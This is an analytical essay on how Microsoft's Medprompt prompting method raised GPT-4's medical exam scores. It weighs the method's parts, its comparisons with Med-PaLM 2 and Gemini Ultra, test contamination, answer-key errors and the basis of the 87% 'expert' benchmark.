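Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, added the techniques in a different order in *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval*. They started with a small open medical model, Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha, which scored 62.5% on MedQA without examples. Chain of thought raised the score to 64.3%, a vote among five answers to 64.8%, and shuffling the options to 65.1%. Adding similar worked examples last brought it to 69.6%. The examples added 4.5 of the 7.1 points gained,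 and chain of thought 1.8. This series differs from Microsoft's in model as well as order, and its last step both introduces examples and selects them by similarity. Microsoft did these in two steps, which together added 3.3 points, almost as much as chain of thought added there.

The Barcelona experiments also separate the effects of voting and of shuffling the answer options, which Microsoft measured only in combination. On MedQA, shuffling added 0.2 points to an ordinary vote of five runs and 3.5 points to a vote of 20. On three other medical question sets, it added between 0.9 and 2.1 points to a vote of five.

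In their final comparison, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues used 20 runs and examples whose reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model. Scores on MedQA rose by 7.5 to 17.4 points across seven models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest, gained the most, going from 63.7% to 81.1%. The general approach therefore works on models other than GPT-4. But most of these models used explanations written by a stronger model, so their gains don't show how well Medprompt's self-written reasoning works.

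### Where the same parts fail

Chains of thought and worked examples can also lower a model's score. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* reports tests of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on MedMCQA. The smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, scored 47.6% when it answered directly. Asking it to reason first turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 5.7 points. Adding three plain examples to the prompt lowered its score by 11.9 points. Voting across four orders of the answer options helped, scoring 49.0% on a sample of 1,000 questions, compared with an average of 45.1% for the single orders.

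The paper concludes that prompting techniques developed on general models do not transfer to medical ones, but the model's small size could explain the result equally well. The experimenters also limited every response to 256 tokens and marked it wrong if their program could not find an answer in it. Some of the loss from chain of thought may have come from responses that reached the limit before giving an answer.

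In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested Medprompt on 36 textbook patient cases, using three general models. The models chose from lists of options at successive stages of each case. With Medprompt, GPT-4o selected 50.7% of the appropriate diagnostic tests, up from 30.8%. But its score on the earlier task of listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms fell from 71.1% to 56.0%.

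In that study, similar examples did not consistently work better than random ones. This was a hard test of retrieval because the pool of examples held only about 30% of the cases, or roughly 11. A search for the closest five would return almost half the pool, however little those cases had in common with the patient in question. A close match is much more likely in MedQA's far larger training set.

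Of Medprompt's components, voting has helped most consistently. When Nori and colleagues tried them on o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, the shuffled vote improved results on every benchmark, while worked examples generally made no difference or lowered scores. Chain-of-thought prompting produced the largest gain for GPT-4, but o1-preview reasons without it, and OpenAI advises against using it with that model.

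### GPT-4's reasoning against the clinicians'

GPT-4 does better with chains of thought it wrote itself than with the expert-written ones from Med-PaLM 2. In Nori and colleagues' comparison, which used five fixed examples and no voting, it scored 83.8% on MedQA with the experts' reasoning and 86.9% with its own, a difference of about 39 questions.

GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the experts' explanations and 83.9% in the ablation with five random examples and no reasoning, so the explanations apparently gave it no advantage over a plain list of solved questions. This result covers only one set of expert-written examples, designed for another company's model, and does not show that clinicians in general write worse explanations.

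Chain of thought was the most valuable part of Medprompt, but some of the same researchers had seen no benefit from it eight months earlier, in March 2023. Nori, King and colleagues had tested it on the official 376-question USMLE sample exam. They first asked GPT-4 to "think step by step", then put its reasoning into a second prompt and asked for the answer.

The two results do not contradict each other. The March prompt asked for reasoning but did not show what it should look like, whereas Medprompt includes five complete explanations that each lead to a correct answer. The researchers noted in March that a different chain-of-thought prompt might do better. The sample exam is also small enough that a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. A gain of 3.4 points, the amount that chain of thought later added on MedQA, would be about 13 of the exam's 376 questions, and the standard error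 of a single score is 1.9 points. The newer version of GPT-4 may also have contributed to the difference.

In another preliminary experiment in March, the researchers replaced their random examples with the ones that clinicians had chosen for Google's Flan-PaLM. These examples had answers but no chains of thought.

| Question set | Random examples | Clinicians' examples |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | 78.6% | 78.2% |
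| MedQA, four options | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| MedMCQA | 72.4% | 71.4% |
| PubMedQA | 74.4% | 74.0% |

GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the clinicians' questions on one set and slightly lower on three, and no difference exceeded one point. Expert selection of the questions therefore made almost no difference. The choice of explanations to accompany them mattered more, and GPT-4 wrote the best ones.

### The questions that the researchers held back

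Designing a prompt involves many small decisions, such as how many examples to include and how to phrase the instructions. If researchers try 20 versions on the same 100 questions and keep the one with the highest score, some of that version's advantage will be luck. The prompt fits the peculiarities of those questions and does less well on new ones. This overfitting can happen even though the model's weights never change.

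Nori and colleagues guarded against overfitting the prompt to the test questions by setting aside a random 20% of each question set, which they call the "eyes-off" data. They did not examine these questions or use them to improve the prompt, and tested Medprompt on them only at the end. Averaged over the nine sets, Medprompt scored 91.3% on the held-back questions and 90.6% on the rest. It scored higher on the held-back questions in six of the nine sets.

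The held-back questions show no sign of overfitting, but this check could detect only a fairly large amount. Twenty percent of the medical genetics set is just 20 questions, so each is worth 5 points, and the average gives this set the same weight as MedMCQA with its 837 held-back questions. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 1.3 points, so the check could easily miss a true drop of one point but would probably have caught a drop of four or five. Since Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 by about four points on average, overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

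The held-back questions came from the same public datasets as the others, so the check cannot show whether GPT-4 had seen them during training. They also share their sources with the worked examples in the prompt. A held-back MedQA question, for instance, comes from the same three exam-preparation sites as the MedQA examples and probably resembles some of them closely. High scores on the held-back data therefore show that Medprompt works on more questions of the same kind, but not whether it works on questions from other sources.

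### Exams outside medicine

Nori and colleagues also tested Medprompt on eight more multiple-choice sets. Six were MMLU subjects: electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology. The other two were closer to medicine, with questions in the style of the NCLEX, the US licensing exam for nurses. Medprompt improved on GPT-4's zero-shot score by an average of 7.3 points on these eight sets, compared with 7.1 on the nine medical sets.

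This is good evidence that the researchers had not tailored the method to medical questions. A gain of the same size in subjects such as philosophy and accounting also suggests that Medprompt helps GPT-4 make better use of whatever it knows about the subject of a multiple-choice exam. That effect is broader than the one Nori and colleagues describe when they write that Medprompt "unleashes medical specialist skills in GPT-4", and it depends on GPT-4 already having the medical knowledge.

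Both averages use zero-shot prompting as the baseline, which makes Medprompt's gains look somewhat larger, because five random examples alone provided 2.2 points of the improvement on MedQA. The additional exams were also all multiple-choice, so they extend the result to other subjects but not to other kinds of task.

### The MMLU contest with Gemini Ultra

In December 2023, the month after the Medprompt paper, Google announced Gemini Ultra, a general-purpose model. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report, the model scored 90.04% across all 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. Google presented it as the first model to exceed 89.8%, the benchmark authors' estimate of expert performance. Microsoft responded within days with a higher score for GPT-4.

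Both companies relied on elaborate prompting. For Gemini Ultra, Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question and accepted the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave without any chain of thought. Google used a separate group of questions to choose the required level of agreement.

Microsoft first applied ordinary Medprompt, then increased the number of runs from 5 to 20. GPT-4 was still behind, so the team built an extended version called Medprompt+. *Steering at the Frontier* describes how it adds a set of simple prompts to the usual ones and combines the two groups of answers. GPT-4 helps decide how much weight each group gets, and the method also uses the probabilities that GPT-4 assigns to the candidate answers. OpenAI did not yet give outside users those probabilities, so at first they could not have reproduced the result.

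| Prompt | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| 32 chains of thought | 87.29% | 90.04% |
| Medprompt, 5 runs | 89.1% | |
| Medprompt, 20 runs | 89.56% | |
| Medprompt+ | 90.10% | |

Whether GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra scored higher depended on the prompt. GPT-4 led by 2.7 points with five examples and trailed by about the same amount with Google's method, which used 32 chains of thought. That method added 6.3 points to Gemini Ultra's score but only 0.9 to GPT-4's. Medprompt+ added 3.7 points to GPT-4's score, so a prompting method developed for one model can understate how well another can perform.

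Standard Medprompt also helped less on MMLU as a whole than on the medical exams. It raised GPT-4's score by 2.7 points over a five-example prompt, while the same comparison on MedQA showed a gain of 6.3. The average gain of 7.3 points on the eight additional exams was measured from the lower zero-shot baseline, so it is a poor guide to what Medprompt adds to an ordinary few-shot prompt across MMLU.

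Microsoft's final lead was 0.06 points. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, so the lead amounts to eight or nine answers, far less than the variation expected from chance. Microsoft also developed Medprompt+ with Google's score as the target and does not mention holding back any questions this time. Errors in the answer key are another problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) rechecked a sample of the benchmark by hand, tracing questions to their original sources where possible, and found a non-negligible proportion of errors. If only 1% of the key were wrong, that would affect about 140 questions, many times the number that separated the two models.

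## Was it a fair contest between an untouched generalist and a specialist?

Microsoft presented the Medprompt result as evidence that "prompting strategies alone" can bring out specialist expertise in a generalist model, but GPT-4's 3.7-point lead over Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA can't be attributed to prompting alone. Different companies had built the two systems on different general-purpose models, and Google had also put a lot of work into prompting. The GPT-4 that scored 90.2% was probably also a different version from the one that had scored 81.4% in March.

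### Which GPT-4 took the test?

Medprompt's 90.2% is 11.3 points higher than the 78.9% GPT-4 scored without examples in March 2023. However, the ablation starts from a score of 81.7%, also without examples, so 2.8 of those points were there before the researchers added any part of Medprompt.

A newer model is the most likely explanation. The researchers' clearest statement on this came in 2024, when Nori and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 Turbo had powered the original Medprompt. That fits the label "GPT-4-1106", which Microsoft used for the model in its MMLU results of December 2023. The digits stand for November 6, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in 2023.

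Elsewhere the labels conflict. A table in the 2024 paper attributes the March score of 81.4% to GPT-4 Turbo, which did not exist in March, while a footnote attributes it to the initial GPT-4 release. In the Medprompt paper, Nori and colleagues describe the ablation's baselines of 81.7% and 83.9% as prior work from March, but the March scores were 78.9% and 81.4%. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, a summary from 2024, credits the 90.2% to GPT-4 in the text but plots Medprompt with GPT-4 Turbo in a cost chart.

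A different baseline prompt could also have raised the score. In March, the researchers made GPT-4 answer immediately with a single letter. They also drew five new examples for each question from the rest of the test set, although the Medprompt paper calls that prompting "fixed". The zero-shot and five-example baselines rose by similar amounts, 2.8 and 2.5 points, which could reflect either a better model or a change in the instructions common to both prompts. It is therefore reasonable, but not certain, to infer that about 3 of the 11 points came from the newer model.

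GPT-4 Turbo isn't known to have had medical training either, so the change of version doesn't make GPT-4 less of a generalist. But it does mean that the prompt deserves less credit. If the original GPT-4 had stayed 2.5 points behind at every step, Medprompt would have taken it to 87.7%. That is about 15 questions ahead of Med-PaLM 2's best score, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The estimate may be too low, because a good prompt can correct some of the mistakes that a better model avoids without it.

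### What alignment training had cost

After pretraining GPT-4 on text, OpenAI used human judgments of its answers to train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful or biased output. This phase is often called alignment training, and GPT-4-base is the model before it. OpenAI never sold GPT-4-base to the public, but Nori and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, were able to test it.

GPT-4-base scored 86.1% on MedQA with five plain examples and one run per question. This result came out in April 2023, seven months before Medprompt. The score was 0.4 points, or about 5 questions, below Med-PaLM 2's record of 86.5%, and slightly above the 85.4% that Med-PaLM 2's general medical version reached with 44 runs per question.

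The released GPT-4 scored 4.7 points lower than GPT-4-base with five examples, and 5.6 points lower with none (78.9% against 84.5%). Nori and colleagues put the base model's advantage at 3–5% across their question sets, but it varied widely. On MedMCQA it was only 1.3 points, and in professional medicine the released model got three more questions right. OpenAI had found that alignment training did not hurt performance on the exams it tested.

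The March study did not establish why alignment training lowered the scores. The training may have changed how GPT-4 answers more than what it knows. Exam websites print questions followed by answers, so answering with a single letter is close to what a model does during pretraining. Alignment training teaches it to reply to people, usually with an explanation, which the March prompt did not allow.

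If that is right, a prompt that lets the model reason should recover much of the loss. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The scores are consistent with this explanation. Medprompt raised the released model's score by 8.8 points, from 81.4% to 90.2%, but the first 4.7 points only brought GPT-4 back to the level of GPT-4-base.

The other 4.1 points, about 52 questions, are beyond what GPT-4-base scored with a plain prompt. Medprompt may still have drawn out knowledge the model already had, since a base model may also know more than five plain examples bring out, but GPT-4-base's 86.1% is not evidence for that. Matching totals also don't show that Medprompt restored the same answers that alignment training had lost. Showing that would require comparing the two models question by question, ideally with Medprompt applied to both.

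### What happens with equal prompts?

GPT-4's five-example scores from March look weak beside Med-PaLM 2's best scores, most of which depend on elaborate prompting. Singhal and colleagues also tested Med-PaLM 2 with plain few-shot prompts, which allows a fairer comparison. Here all three models have five plain examples (three for Med-PaLM 2 on PubMedQA):

| Question set | GPT-4-base | GPT-4, March 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 |
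|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 86.1% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| PubMedQA | 77.4% | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| MedMCQA | 73.7% | 72.4% | 71.3% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 88.7% | 86.4% | 88.3% |
| MMLU medical genetics | 97.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| MMLU anatomy | 83.0% | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 92.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| MMLU college biology | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| MMLU college medicine | 80.9% | 76.3% | 80.9% |

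GPT-4 led Med-PaLM 2 on four question sets and trailed on five, and its average score was 0.7 points lower. GPT-4-base led on six, tied on one and trailed on two. Clinicians chose the examples in Google's prompts, while Microsoft's were picked at random, but in Microsoft's trial, switching between the two kinds of example changed GPT-4's scores by no more than a point. The original GPT-4 was therefore roughly level with Med-PaLM 2 before Medprompt existed.

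Chain-of-thought prompts allow an even closer comparison on MedQA. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the worked reasoning from Google's paper and one run per question. Med-PaLM 2 scored 83.7% with chain-of-thought examples and a vote among 11 runs.

Both models then improved with further prompting. The GPT-4 scores below are from the ablation, so they probably belong to the newer version:

| Prompt | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 |
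|---|---|---|
| Five plain examples | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| With chains of thought | 83.7% (vote of 11) | 87.3% (one run) |
| Each team's full method | 85.4% (44 runs) | 90.2% (5 runs) |
| Total gain | 5.7 points | 6.3 points |

Google's prompting raised its model's score almost as much as Microsoft's raised GPT-4's, although it took nearly nine times as many runs. GPT-4 led this version of Med-PaLM 2 by 4.2 points with plain examples and by 4.8 points with the full methods, so most of its final lead existed before either team used elaborate prompting. GPT-4 needed Medprompt to beat the published record, but a stronger starting model explains its lead over Med-PaLM 2 better than a superior prompt does.

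The record of 86.5% came from a variant of Med-PaLM 2 that Google had fine-tuned on MedQA alone. The published breakdown by prompting method covers the general medical version, so we can't tell how much prompting contributed to the record. Comparing GPT-4 with the MedQA-only variant favors the specialist, because GPT-4 was a product for general use and its nearest equivalent was the general medical version, which could also answer consumers' questions. Against that version, Medprompt's lead on MedQA grows from 47 questions to about 61.

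Google also reported Med-PaLM 2's score from whichever prompting method did best on each question set, which favors the model because the highest of several scores tends to include some luck. On PubMedQA, at least, the team explored prompts on separate development questions.

### Does the question bank count as medical training?

GPT-4 was untouched in the sense that Microsoft did not change its weights, but Microsoft tested it together with a searchable bank of solved medical questions. For MedQA, Medprompt draws its examples from the same 10,178 training questions that Google used to fine-tune Med-PaLM 2.

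There is a good case that this matters, because people with medical knowledge wrote those questions and their answer key. The system therefore depended on expert work, even though no clinician helped to design the prompt. Nori and colleagues note that examples in a prompt "can offer effects similar to fine-tuning". The method would also have little to search in a field without thousands of solved questions, however capable the model is.

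The best reply is that GPT-4 could have done nearly as well without the bank of 10,178 questions. It scored 86.9%, a few questions above Med-PaLM 2's best score, when every prompt contained the same five solved questions from the bank, with GPT-4's own reasoning and no vote. In the ablation, choosing similar examples instead of random ones added 1.1 points, and the vote doesn't use an answer key. Med-PaLM 2 had also trained on far more medical material than Medprompt gives GPT-4 for any one question.

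The reply is convincing about the size of the effect. Most of Medprompt's gain does not depend on a large bank, although the part that does helped turn a negligible lead into a clear one. However, Microsoft showed that a generalist can use specialist data from its prompt without any training on it, so it would be wrong to describe the result as GPT-4's performance without such data.

### The missing experiments

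To separate the effects of the general model, the medical training and the prompt, researchers would have to vary one while holding the others constant. The 2023 papers fill only four of the twelve cells in such a comparison on MedQA:

| Model | Five plain examples | Ensemble refinement | Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (ablation version) | 83.9% | — | 90.2% |
| GPT-4 with medical fine-tuning | — | — | — |
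| PaLM 2 before medical fine-tuning | — | — | — |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 79.7% | 85.4% | — |

Running Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2 would show whether the specialist model would have gained as much from Microsoft's prompt as GPT-4 did. If Medprompt had added the same 6.3 points, Med-PaLM 2 would have reached 86.0%, still well short of GPT-4's 90.2%. But a model already trained on the MedQA questions might gain less from seeing them again as examples. Microsoft's researchers would have had difficulty running this test. In March they had noted that Google's earlier medical model, Med-PaLM, was not publicly available, and they had taken its scores from Google's paper.

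Comparing GPT-4 with a medically fine-tuned version would test the broader claim that generalists no longer need specialist training. Beating another company's specialist does not settle the question, because GPT-4 might have scored higher still with medical training. Nori and colleagues suggested in March that medical datasets might improve GPT-4 further, and they wrote in the Medprompt paper that fine-tuning "may offer synergistic benefits" alongside prompting.

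To judge the specialist, we most need PaLM 2's score without medical training, which Singhal and colleagues don't give in their main results. With five plain examples, Flan-PaLM had scored 60.3% on MedQA and Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%. That 19.4-point improvement reflects both a stronger general model and medical fine-tuning. The fine-tuning added less than two points if PaLM 2 alone would have scored 78%, but almost ten if it would have scored 70%. Without PaLM 2's actual score, GPT-4's win could mean that medical fine-tuning does little, or that it does a lot but Google applied it to a weaker model.

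### Medical models against their own base models

Researchers can make this kind of comparison directly with open models, because they can download both a medical model and the general model it was built from. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) did so in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* for seven medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most were versions of Llama or Mistral, two families of general models, that developers had trained further on medical text, mainly PubMed articles. The tests covered 13 sets of questions, including MedMCQA, PubMedQA, two versions of MedQA and nine MMLU subjects.

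The researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. They combined 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of three examples, tried all 110 combinations on validation questions, and used the best one for the test. To allow for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the two models each time. They counted a win only if the middle 95% of those differences were all above zero.

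Medical training rarely helped. In 89 comparisons with three examples in the prompt, the medical model won 11, tied 44 and lost 34. Only one of the seven medical models, BioMistral-7B, won more often than it lost, both with and without examples, and its scores were fairly low. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models had little left to learn from PubMed because common general training datasets already include it.

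They also showed that a less careful comparison could easily reach the opposite conclusion. When they gave both models the prompt that suited the medical one and counted any higher score as a win, the medical models' zero-shot win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%. The 2023 contest was fairer in one respect, because Microsoft and Google each developed prompts for their own model. But neither team tried the other's full method on its own model, and Microsoft knew which score it had to beat.

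The 34 losses make medical training look more harmful than it was. The scoring program required an exact match with one of the answers, so a model that rambled or named two options got no credit. When the researchers allowed only the answer letters as output, losses fell from 38% of comparisons to about 15%, ties rose to 74%, and wins stayed near 11%. Medical training had apparently made many of the models worse at giving answers in the required form without reducing their medical knowledge.

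Reading PubMed articles is also quite different from Med-PaLM 2's training, which consisted largely of exam questions. In an extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) came closer to Google's approach by fine-tuning both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The earlier medical training then gave the medical models a small but statistically significant advantage on exam-style questions, 1.6 points on average. It gave them no advantage on questions about clinical notes, the records that doctors write about their patients.

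Other kinds of training can look like medical expertise, as the results for Clinical-Camel-70B show. Without examples in the prompt, it beat its base model, Llama-2-70B, on seven of eight sets of questions about clinical notes and lost on none. Only three of the sets had notes short enough to leave room for three examples. With those examples added, it beat the base model on none of the three sets and lost on two. Llama-2-70B had no training in following instructions, whereas Clinical-Camel's training included conversations. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain Clinical-Camel's advantage without examples.

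### What newer comparisons add

Some medical models released since then compare better with their base models. In *Medmarks*, published in May 2026, six recent medical models generally outperformed their general-purpose counterparts on most of the datasets. The comparison does not always isolate the effect of medical knowledge. Baichuan-M2, for instance, had a mean win rate of 0.552, compared with 0.500 for its base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, but it had also been trained to reason before answering, which the base model had not.

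*Tug of Watts* (2026) reports a clearer gain. Fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen3-14B, a general model from Alibaba, from 74.7% to 81.0% on a group of medical question sets that includes MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Smaller models in the same family improved less. On MedQA, the fine-tuned model scored 72.3%, nine points below GPT-4's score with five plain examples in March 2023. Fine-tuning can therefore help a model considerably without making up for a large difference in general ability.

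A model may score better after medical fine-tuning for reasons other than new medical knowledge. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model from Meta, on six medical specialties separately. If the training mainly added facts, the model trained on cardiology should do best on cardiology questions, but none of the six specialties had its best result from the model trained on it. The top cardiology score, 69.9%, came from the model trained on neurology. If the choice of specialty made no difference, six mismatches would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the result fits that explanation well. It is much harder to reconcile with a large effect from specialty knowledge.

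These findings make it likely that fine-tuning on exam questions raised Med-PaLM 2's exam scores. They also suggest that much of the improvement may have been practice at the task, which GPT-4 could get in part from five worked examples in a prompt. Such practice doesn't necessarily carry over to other medical work. On a test based on real clinical records in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), two small medical models, MedGemma-4B and m1-7B-23K, did worse than their base models, although both had shown strong gains on exam sets such as MedQA. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, had the highest average on the clinical records among open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

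## Did GPT-4 reach the level of a medical expert?

Researchers usually compare MedQA results with two human scores, a pass mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a plain prompt, well above the pass mark. It later scored 90.2% with Medprompt, above the expert score too. That puts it level with very good exam candidates. The evidence that it matched experienced doctors is much weaker, partly because the expert score does not come from experienced doctors.

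### Who were the experts?

The 87% is usually credited to Liévin and colleagues, who published a table comparing language models with people on three question sets. They did not identify the experts in the table, but they explained in an appendix to the December 2022 version of their paper that 87% is the 95th percentile of human test-takers. They took the figure from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the MMLU benchmark.

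Hendrycks and colleagues put the 95th-percentile accuracy of real USMLE candidates at "around 87%". They cite no source and do not say which year or which of the exam's three Steps the figure refers to. They used it to estimate expert performance across all 57 MMLU subjects, relying on "an educated guess" for subjects where they could not find a 95th-percentile score. Their overall estimate was 89.8%, which Google later said Gemini Ultra had exceeded.

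The "expert" is therefore someone who scored higher than about 95% of test takers. Most test takers are medical students and recent graduates, since doctors take the USMLE to get a license. A score in the top 5% is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how a cardiologist with 20 years of practice would do, who might well score lower on questions about pediatrics or biochemistry.

The 87% figure also comes from a different set of questions. Liévin and colleagues found MedQA considerably harder than MMLU's professional medicine questions, which are also in the style of the USMLE. Codex scored about 56% on MedQA and 70% on the MMLU set, yet Liévin and colleagues list the same human scores, 60% and 87%, for both. If people also find MedQA harder, the best candidates would score below 87% on it. On the other hand, MedQA's four-option questions are easier than the originals because one wrong option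 was deleted, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The pass mark has a clearer source, the USMLE website. It is also approximate, but that matters less because GPT-4 scored 20 to 30 points above it.

The expert scores for the other two question sets come from different kinds of people again:

| Question set | Quoted expert score | Whose score it is | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87% | USMLE candidate at the 95th percentile | 90.2% |
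| MedMCQA | 90% | "Merit candidate" in Indian entrance exams | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 78% | One human rater | 82.0% |

On MedMCQA, GPT-4 fell 10.9 points short of the quoted expert score, or about 456 of 4,183 questions. An earlier version of the table by Liévin and colleagues gives that score as "≥90.0" and attributes it to a merit candidate, meaning one of the best performers in a competitive exam. GPT-4 would count as an expert by its MedQA score but not by its MedMCQA score, which is a good reason not to put much weight on either label.

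Later papers mostly leave out these details. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) and *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) both cite 87% simply as the score of human experts.

### How precise is the comparison?

Two other models came close to 87% in 2023: GPT-4-base scored 86.1% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. On the test's 1,273 questions, reaching 87% would have taken about 11 or 12 more right answers for GPT-4-base and six or seven more for Med-PaLM 2. The 95% margin of error on each model's score is nearly two points either way, so the differences among the three figures are too small for the test to distinguish. As far as this test can show, Med-PaLM 2 had matched the expert score six months before Medprompt.

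GPT-4 scored 90.2%, answering about 41 more questions correctly than a candidate with 87% would have. The gap is more than three standard errors.

However, the calculation treats 87% as exact, when it is a rounded figure from another set of questions. If candidates at the 95th percentile would really score 89% on MedQA, GPT-4's lead would shrink to 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. The sample is large enough to measure GPT-4's score well, but the human score is less certain.

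### Errors in the answer key

A model can also lose points for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. In 2024, a Google team developing Med-Gemini, a group of medical models based on Gemini, had at least three US physicians check each question in the MedQA test set (Saab, Tu et al., *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, 2024). The physicians judged that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% had the wrong answer in the key and 0.7% were ambiguous. Together, these were 7.4% of the test, or about 94 questions.

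Someone with perfect medical knowledge should score roughly 94% to 97%, because some of the questions are flawed. The answer key is wrong on 2.9% of them, which limits the score to 97.1%. Another 4.5% are incomplete or ambiguous, and guessing blindly among four options on all of those would lower the score by another 3.4 points, to about 93.7%. GPT-4 with Medprompt gave 125 wrong answers, so at least 31 of them were on questions that the physicians considered sound.

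The flawed questions do not set a firm limit on scores. Nori and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview later scored 96.0%, with about 51 wrong answers. Even if all 51 were on flawed questions, o1-preview must have agreed with the answer key on at least 43 of the 94 flawed questions. Removing the flawed questions raised Med-Gemini's score only from 91.1% to 91.8%, which implies that it had also matched the key on about four in five of them.

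One possible reason is that a question that refers to a missing image may still contain enough clues to answer it. The physicians may also have been too strict. A less favorable explanation is that the models had seen the published answers, including the wrong ones, during training. The re-labeling cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

The errors make the comparison with people slightly unfair to GPT-4, because they are specific to MedQA. The candidates behind the 87% took the real exam, whose sponsors had vetted the questions and answers.

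Other medical question sets probably have more errors than MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 12 recent models and found that all of them missed 12 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, 48 of 1,000 sampled from MedMCQA, and 42 of PubMedQA's 500. One PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index, which measures how well stroke patients manage daily tasks, is an adequate outcome measure on its own. The answer key gives "yes", but all 12 models answered "no".

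Across four question sets, all 12 models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. This suggests the answer key may be wrong, although models trained on similar web pages can also make the same mistake. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107, but no clinicians checked its judgments. Even if the key were wrong for all 48 MedMCQA questions in this group, that would explain less than half of GPT-4's shortfall against the 90% expert score.

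### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is a more serious concern than errors in the answer key. MedQA has been public since 2020, and its questions were on websites before that. If GPT-4 was trained on the questions and their answers, its score would partly measure memorization. Microsoft's held-back questions cannot rule this out, because they came from the same public sets.

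In March 2023, Nori and colleagues tried to detect memorized questions by giving GPT-4 the first half of a question and asking it to continue. They counted how many characters they would have to change to turn its continuation into the real second half. A near-perfect match would be strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorized the text, because it would be unlikely to produce a patient's exact age, symptoms and blood results by chance.

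The probe found no near-exact matches in the official USMLE practice materials, but it did find them in other public datasets. For SQuAD, a widely used collection of reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4 produced such matches about 17% of the time. The probe can therefore detect some memorization, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't know what share of memorized questions it would catch. Like a student who has seen a question before, a model could remember the answer without being able to recite the patient's blood results.

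The official materials offer a second check. One set, the USMLE Sample Exam, is free to download, while the other, the Self Assessment, is for sale and sits behind a paywall. If GPT-4 had relied heavily on memorized questions, it should have done better on the free set. These are its scores without examples:

| | Sample Exam (free) | Self Assessment (paywalled) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 80.7% | 83.5% |
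| Step 2 | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Step 3 | 89.8% | 81.3% |

GPT-4 did better on the paywalled questions than on the public ones for two Steps and worse for the third, and the simple averages are within a point of each other. This is some evidence against memorization, although people copy paid questions onto public websites, and the two sets may differ in difficulty.

Google could search its model's training data directly. Singhal and colleagues counted a test question as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in that data. By this definition, only 12 MedQA questions (0.9%) overlapped, but lowering the threshold to 120 characters raised the count to 142, or about 11%. In MMLU medical genetics, 48 of 100 questions overlapped even with the 512-character threshold, probably because short questions are easier to match in full.

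Med-PaLM 2 scored somewhat higher on overlapping questions in most sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on MedMCQA. Copied text therefore explains little of Med-PaLM 2's MedQA score. These counts cover only Google's data, not GPT-4's. A search for matching text would also miss paraphrased questions.

### Exams that the models could not have memorized

The best way to rule out memorized questions is to use an exam written after the model was trained. In their 2024 follow-up, Nori and colleagues used Japan's February 2024 national medical licensing exam. They excluded questions with images or more than one right answer, and gave the models the remaining 275 five-option questions in the original Japanese.

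GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.3% on the exam with five examples in the prompt and 92.7% with Medprompt. The pass mark is typically about 80%. The model was the November 2023 version, released three months before the exam, so the questions cannot have been in its training data.

The score of 92.7% on 275 questions has a 95% margin of error of about three points, so even the low end is well above the pass mark. Medprompt raised the score by 5.4 points, or 15 questions, close to the 6.3 points it added on MedQA in the ablation. A gain of 15 questions is only about two standard errors, but the similar gain on MedQA makes chance a less likely explanation.

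This is the strongest evidence that GPT-4's exam scores reflect more than memorized questions, although some questions in a new exam will resemble those of earlier years. It does not show expert performance, because Nori and colleagues compare the models only with the pass mark, not with the best candidates. A person can also fail the Japanese exam despite a high score by choosing four or more "forbidden options", answers that mark a candidate as unsafe, but the researchers did not apply this rule to the models.

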